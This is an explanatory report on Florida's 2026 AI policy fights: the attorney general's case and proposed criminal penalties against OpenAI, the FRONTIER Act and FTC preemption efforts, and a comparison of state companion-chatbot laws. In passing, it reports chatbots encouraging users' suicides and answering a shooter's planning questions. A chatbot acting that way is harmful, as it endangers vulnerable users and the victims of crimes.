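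OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Uthmeier filed the motion, and resumed it on October 1. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that the company wanted to work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position suited OpenAI as a defendant, but it had merit, because an injunction against OpenAI would still let Florida teenagers open accounts with its competitors. The AI Bill of Rights would have applied to every companion chatbot platform.

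Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, still listed the September motion as the latest step in the case in mid-November.

### The proposal for criminal penalties

In Tampa on September 8, Uthmeier announced his plan for a criminal law that would make a company liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that took part in a crime. He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but that the corporation that designed it, trained it and collected the subscription can be.

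His office had not drafted a bill, so the details come from his remarks and news reports. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, he would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The Capitolist's list uses "or" instead of "and", which could include companies that control only one of these.

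That word could determine who is liable. Suppose a gym in Tampa rents a chatbot for its website and chooses how strictly it filters conversations. If "practical control" means control over all four things, only the developer could be liable. If control over the safety settings is enough, the gym could be guilty of a crime that a customer planned with its chatbot. If distributing the product is enough, an app store could be liable for every AI app it carries. A sensible bill would impose liability only on those who controlled the feature that helped the criminal.

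Uthmeier described the conduct only in general terms, as aiding or abetting a crime or participating in one. His main example is the FSU case, but he has also cited chatbots that encouraged users to kill themselves. Encouraging a suicide might not fit an aiding-and-abetting law as easily, because suicide is not a crime in Florida, though deliberately assisting one is.

He listed four sanctions: heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitorship and possibly a suspension of business in the state. Under monitorship, an outsider normally checks a company's conduct and reports to a court. He did not say how large the fines would be. The state's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so an ordinary fine would hardly be noticeable. A monitor with access to its safety decisions would be more intrusive, and a suspension would cut off what the complaint describes as millions of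 Florida users, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

Uthmeier's plan would also hold chatbots liable for medical advice. He said he would work with the state Board of Medicine on rules against the unlicensed practice of medicine. This resembles DeSantis's December 2025 request to stop AI from offering "licensed" therapy, which Leek left out of SB 482, but it might be much broader because a chatbot can give medical advice without claiming to be a doctor.

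#### How it differs from the AI Bill of Rights

SB 482 would have given companies duties before anything went wrong. A company whose companion app never reminded a child to take a break would have broken the law even if the child came to no harm. Uthmeier's proposal would apply only once the app had helped someone commit a crime, and having issued such reminders might not be a defense. The bill would also have mostly protected chatbot users, while the criminal proposal is largely about those users' victims.

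Companies would probably find the bill easier to obey, despite its vague definitions, because a lawyer can check whether an app has a consent form, while nobody can promise that a chatbot will never help a user commit a crime. But legislators cannot list every dangerous thing a chatbot might do, and SB 482, though dozens of pages long, did not address an adult asking a chatbot when a campus is crowded.

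### Intent

The proposal's main gap is that Uthmeier's office did not specify what level of knowledge, intent or involvement would make a company guilty. Companies ordinarily commit crimes through people, such as a manager who orders the illegal dumping of waste. In the FSU case, as Uthmeier's office has described it, no employee is known to have read Ikner's questions before the shooting, let alone wanted to help him.

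Uthmeier replies that "AI is not a silent tool", because it answers questions and walks a person through a plan. A chatbot does differ from a hardware store that sells everyone the same hammer, because it writes a new answer for a particular user. This difference also helps his case against *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the attackers' group used their services like anyone else. But it shows only that the product took an active part, not that the company had a guilty mind, and a chatbot's words are not obviously evidence of its maker's intentions.

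The legislature could solve much of this by requiring proof of recklessness, meaning that a company knew its chatbot was giving this kind of help and ignored the risk. Uthmeier seemed to be moving toward this standard when he asked, at the same press conference, how aware executives had been of the crimes. A recklessness rule would make the first case hard to prosecute but later ones easier, because after the publicity over FSU, OpenAI could not plausibly claim it had never thought about users planning a shooting.

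Such a law would also have to define what a company "knows", including whether it knows about a conversation that its software has flagged but no employee has read. Counting the flag as knowledge could lead companies to flag fewer conversations, much as SB 482 gave them a reason not to find out which users were minors. The law could prevent this by also punishing companies that deliberately avoid looking.

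### Causation

A company could also object that its chatbot made no difference. Ikner could have learned when the campus was busy by walking across it, and he could have used a search engine to find out how Florida punishes murder.

This objection is weaker than it sounds because the state would have to prove that the chatbot's answers assisted or encouraged the crime, not that the crime would have failed without them. A lookout, for example, is guilty of helping a burglary even if the burglars never needed him. In Ikner's case, the answer about the busiest time on campus could meet that test more easily than the answer about punishment, which might have discouraged him.

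Causation matters more for the payments to victims. Florida's restitution law covers losses that an offense caused, directly or indirectly, so a family seeking money from OpenAI would need to connect the chatbot's answers to a death. The negligence claim in the state's civil suit raises the same problem. If a shooter asked a chatbot twenty questions over a month and only one answer was useful, a jury would have trouble deciding how much of the harm the company caused.

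Even a careful bill would face opposition from Washington. In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to bar states from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. Uthmeier wants similar penalties. The AI Bill of Rights conflicted less directly with the framework.

### A new governor and the 2027 session

Term limits kept DeSantis from running again in November 2026. Byron Donalds, a Republican endorsed by Trump, beat the Democrat David Jolly. Donalds led by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). Trump had carried the state by about 13 points in 2024. AI came up in the campaign mostly through data centers, as part of a wider argument about the cost of living, including taxes and home insurance.

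*Republican Byron Donalds wins Florida governor's race* (Soule and Newborn, 2026) reports that Donalds takes office on January 5, 2027. In June he offered to look at the AI Bill of Rights again, but he did not promise to sign it.

The change of speaker may matter more, because Perez was the obstacle both times. His successor, Sam Garrison, now calls the dangers of AI urgent, but he could prefer a different measure, such as Uthmeier's criminal penalties or a short law on companion chatbots.

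The next regular session begins in March 2027. Supporters of the AI Bill of Rights will need a new bill, which gives them a chance to fix the data rules in the old one. Uthmeier needs a text and a sponsor for his criminal law, and said in September that he had spoken with several interested lawmakers. If they write that law first, Florida could punish a company whose chatbot helped a killer, but still not require companies to get a parent's permission before their chatbots talk to a child.

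## Federal limits and other states' chatbot laws, May to December 2026

By June 2026, eleven states, not including Florida, had passed chatbot laws. Members of Congress and federal agencies kept looking for ways to limit state AI laws. Any such limit could override parts of an AI bill that Florida passes in 2027.

### Colorado's rewrite

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by AI systems in decisions such as hiring or lending. The law required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent it, and the main provisions were due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law, and so did the US Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before any court had ruled.

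The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but they were not the only reason for the change. Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, after businesses complained. The case produced no ruling, so other states still don't know whether the original duties were constitutional.

The federal government can also deter state AI laws without suing. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia legislators held back on AI bills partly because President Trump's December 2025 order threatened states' broadband funding. The Commerce Department then missed its March 2026 deadline for listing the "onerous" state laws, so the legislators had held back before anyone knew which laws would put that funding at risk.

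### The FTC's theory

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, argued in a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws force companies to deceive their customers, which federal law forbids.

The argument is that AI companies lead people to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its answers toward some other goal is deceiving them, in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under this argument, federal law overrides a state law to the extent that it requires such secret steering. FTC (2026) gives Colorado's law as an example, because it "appears to coerce companies" into changing what their models produce.

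Colorado's original rules were an odd target because the state had already repealed them (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). But the statement also criticizes the replacement rules because an AI company might still be liable for discrimination by its customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

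The third step is the weak one. If a company adjusts its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law and tells employers it has done so, it obeys the state without deceiving anyone. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that state rules on transparency or discrimination can arguably coexist with honest disclosure in this way. The FTC could reply that such adjustments are hard to explain fully, so the state law makes deception more likely, but that seems a weak reason to override a statute.

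The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone, and that the First Amendment does not let the government judge which AI answers are accurate enough. The commission had approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC plans to use its powers, and a court would still have to decide whether a particular state law conflicts with Section 5.

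The theory would hardly have applied to Florida's bill. A reminder that a chatbot is not human makes the conversation more truthful. The duty to block sexual material would have changed what a chatbot tells children, but a company could have disclosed the change.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can override all state AI laws. On June 4, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards as well as the most powerful AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

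The draft would have preempted certain state laws for three years. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan presented it as a bipartisan policy that could last. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override California's chatbot laws, so it did not directly threaten rules like Florida's.

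On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the cosponsors, said in a statement published by Obernolte that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would impose duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger of these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

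The bill defines a "catastrophic" risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would not meet that threshold, and neither would the Florida State University shooting.

Section 9 contains the preemption. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

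- telling the public or the state how they manage and test for catastrophic risks
- submitting to outside audits or verification concerning those risks
- reporting safety incidents to government agencies

The text does not specify whether "new" means duties a state adds later or any duties beyond the federal ones. The sponsors seem to have meant the broader meaning. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, and all three passed before the federal bill was introduced.

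Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiration date. But it leaves states free to protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have done to Florida's bill

If both H.R. 9925, as introduced in July, and the Florida Senate's bill had become law, nearly all of Florida's rules would have survived.

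| Part of the Florida bill | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minors and companion chatbots | Survives | States may protect minors, including through parental controls and age checks |
| Notices from bots | Survives | The notices do not concern catastrophic risk |
| Personal data | Survives | Neither do limits on selling or disclosing users' data |
| AI-made likenesses | Survives | Outside all three areas |
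| AI in schools | Survives | States may protect minors and control their own use of AI |
| Government contracts | Survives | States may set their own purchasing rules |
| The attorney general's subpoenas | Mostly survives | A developer might refuse to hand over its tests for catastrophic risks |

H.R. 9925 would restrict Florida much less than the White House framework of March 20, which would probably have overridden the data rule. Speaker Perez wanted Florida to wait for federal action, but the bill does not address companion chatbots. Even if Congress had passed it immediately, Florida parents would have gained no control over their children's chatbots.

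Representative Hunschofsky's HB 659, which would have required yearly reports to the state on crisis-line referrals, might have had more trouble. The third area in Section 9 covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Unlike most of the section, that phrase does not mention catastrophes, so a company could have argued that a suicidal user is a safety incident. The argument is weak, because the heading refers to frontier AI and a crisis referral is not obviously an incident, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

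#### Why the word "developer" matters

The bill defines an AI developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, except a company that only deploys someone else's model. The definition has no minimum size, so a start-up with its own small model could also invoke the preemption, while Franklin's handful of companies would bear the federal duties.

A bicycle shop that rents a support bot is only a deployer, so Florida could regulate it freely. OpenAI trains ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it is a developer even when Florida objects only to how ChatGPT treats users.

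As long as the preemption covers only three areas, this makes little difference. But if Congress kept the definition and barred all state duties on developers, Florida could penalize the bicycle shop for a missing notice while OpenAI, with millions of users in the state, argued that it was exempt. It would be better to base preemption on what a rule regulates. States could then set rules for how a chatbot treats the public, whoever trained it, and leave the regulation of training to the federal government.

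The definition could also affect Attorney General Uthmeier's case against OpenAI. He has asked a Florida court to stop the company from developing models without guardrails from a third party, which is close to the second area in Section 9. Florida would reply that he is using a general consumer-protection law that does not target AI developers. But the FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general who opted in new powers to receive developers' safety reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, twenty times the Florida bill's maximum per violation.

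### Floor preemption and the midterms

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would change Section 9 to floor preemption, leaving stricter state laws in force. The full text was not public as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous failure and California gave them three, California could not enforce its deadline under the July text. A federal floor would allow the three-day deadline because it protects the public better.

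It would sometimes be unclear whether state or federal law was more protective, for example if a state required an audit every six months and the federal law required a more thorough one every year. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide, unless Congress named an official to do so. Industry groups can also fairly object that a floor would leave in place much of the variation between state laws that they wanted to remove. The change would matter very little for Florida's bill, since the July text already left nearly all of it alone.

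Trahan's outline came 16 days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress starting in January. The result probably strengthened her bargaining position, although she had negotiated the original bill while Republicans controlled the House.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on H.R. 9925 by early September except its referral to committees on the day it was introduced. Like SB 482 in Florida, the bill dies if the legislature's term ends before it passes. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill within weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

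In September John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published text showing which ones, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

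Preemption was already difficult when Republicans held both chambers. After the ten-year ban failed in 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching a new version to the annual defense bill that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). In June 2026, Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise. A compromise is even more likely to be necessary with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president who can veto its bills. A strong national ban on state laws now looks unlikely in 2027, and a federal minimum standard that states could exceed looks more plausible.

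### Chatbot laws in other states

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states with chatbot laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to its governor by June and that Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

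Four of the eleven states, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have Republican governors and legislatures. They passed their laws after Trump's December order, so not all Republicans elsewhere shared Perez's view that states should defer to the president. Colorado, also among the eleven, passed rules for chatbots even though it retreated on its discrimination rules.

The table compares the Florida bill with three of the enacted laws.

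| State | Definition of a companion chatbot | Notice that it is not human | Duty on self-harm | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (failed) | Can meet social needs by remembering sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | To minors, at the start and every hour | Alert a consenting parent | The state, for up to $50,000 per violation; minors, for up to $10,000 |
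| California (SB 243) | Can meet social needs, for instance by seeming human and sustaining a relationship | To known minors, every three hours; to others if they could be misled | Keep a protocol that blocks suicide content and refers users to crisis services | Injured people, for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater |
| New York | Designed to simulate a relationship through the same three behaviors as in Florida's bill | To all users, at the start and every three hours | Keep a protocol that detects suicidal users and refers them to crisis services | The state, for up to $15,000 a day |
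| Washington (HB 2225) | Much like California's | To all users, every three hours; to minors, every hour | Keep a protocol that detects suicidal users and refers them to crisis services | The state; injured people, for actual damages, which a court can triple up to a $25,000 cap |

Oregon's SB 1546, enacted on March 31, a week after Washington's law, also lets individuals sue. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes both laws as a new generation that goes beyond California's by regulating design and the ways chatbots keep people engaged.

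#### Definitions

Florida's definition seems to combine California's and New York's. Leek's December text resembled California's, and his February rewrite kept California's phrase about meeting social needs but added New York's three behaviors.

He left out the word "designed" from New York's law, which covers systems "designed" to simulate a relationship. Florida's bill covered systems "capable" of meeting social needs. OpenAI could argue in New York that it designed ChatGPT for work, but that would have been a weaker defense under Florida's bill. California's law is broader than either because a chatbot can meet its definition without asking emotional questions.

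#### Where Florida was stricter

Florida's bill would have given parents far more power than the laws of California, New York and Washington, which do not require a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot or give parents a right to copies of every conversation. The bill would also have required reminders every hour, as Washington now does for minors, while California requires them every three hours.

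A family might have found California's law easier to use than Florida's bill. California's law sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation for a successful plaintiff, while Florida's $10,000 was a maximum. In Washington, a child's distress might not be enough for a private lawsuit, because the state's consumer-protection act, which Mondaq identifies as the basis for such suits, normally requires an injury to someone's "business or property".

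#### Where Florida was looser

The biggest gap between Florida's bill and the other states' laws was on self-harm. California, New York and Washington require a company to have a plan for what its chatbot does when a user talks about suicide, including a referral to a crisis line. Florida's bill would have required only an alert to a parent.

The difference is largest for a teenager who lies about her age. Florida's alert would have reached nobody, while the crisis protocols in the other three states would still apply because they protect users of every age. Florida's alert has an advantage when a parent has access, since a parent can take away a gun or drive to a hospital, which is more than showing a phone number on a screen can do. A good law would require both the alert and a crisis protocol.

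Some of the 2026 laws also address romance more directly than Florida's bill did, requiring companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Florida's bill would have blocked sexual material. But if a parent had consented to the account and the hourly reminder appeared, it would have let a chatbot play a 14-year-old's girlfriend, much as Sewell Setzer's favorite Character had.

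#### Enforcement so far

Several of these laws have yet to take effect. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the start date for Oregon's and Washington's, and WashU Law lists July 1, 2027, for Idaho's and Nebraska's. Florida's bill would have taken effect before all four, on July 1, 2026.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, so courts have had little time to rule on even these. The best-known Florida cases against chatbot companies, Megan Garcia's and Uthmeier's, rely on older laws about defective products and deceptive trade.

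### One national law or many state laws

#### What differing laws cost

A company with users in several states has to follow several sets of rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, many chatbot operators will probably need to comply with the California, Oregon and Washington laws at once, because the three cover similar products but impose different duties.

A start-up with users in California, New York and Washington could meet all three states' notice intervals with one hourly notice, though some adults would find it annoying. It could probably use a single crisis protocol as well. As with Florida's bill, the greater cost would be legal advice on whether each law's definition covers its product.

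The largest estimate of the cost comes from the CCIA, the trade group that opposed Florida's bill. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

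If those assumptions are too optimistic, the true figure is far lower than $600 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what an hourly reminder costs.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about one in nine. The number enacted is the better measure of the patchwork, because companies do not have to obey bills that fail, but it is still large. Businesses may also have to track many of the other bills, because they cannot know in advance which will pass.

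The CCIA has had limited success in stopping such laws one at a time. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

#### What states can do better

States have acted faster than Congress. California's companion chatbot law was in force less than two years after Setzer's death, while Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of November 2026. That speed is a strong argument for state laws when children are already using a product, but a weaker one when the rules are written in haste. Florida's data rule, for example, could have applied to a florist.

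States can also learn from one another. Oregon and Washington built on California's law, and Leek borrowed from other states' definitions. But states learn little from a law unless someone measures its effects. California will require companies to report their crisis referrals each year from July 2027, which should give researchers some data. Florida's bill required no such reports, so the legislature would have had trouble finding out whether the parental alerts helped.

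Colorado's experience supports both sides. The state found problems in its law and replaced it before it took effect, which is easier for a state legislature than for Congress. But any company that spent two years preparing for the original rules wasted at least some of that work.

The third argument for state laws is local accountability. Floridians could vote out legislators who wrote a bad chatbot law, and Senators Grall and Leek argued over a detail, the opt-out for school software, that Congress might never have discussed. But a large state's laws can also affect people in other states. If a company follows California's law everywhere because one version of its app is cheaper, California's legislators have in effect made a rule for children in Florida, whose parents can't vote them out.

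The case for one national law is strongest for rules on training models. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so fifty state safety audits of it would mostly repeat one another. A dangerous model also threatens people in every state, including states that passed no law. H.R. 9925 focuses on rules of this kind.

The case for uniform national rules is weaker for companion chatbots, because a company can show different notices to users in different states. Uniform rules would still save money, but a national law would have to offer real protection in return, and H.R. 9925 contains no rules on companion chatbots. Until Florida or Congress passes such rules, Florida children may benefit when companies apply California's rules nationwide, but Uthmeier could not enforce those rules if a company stopped following them.
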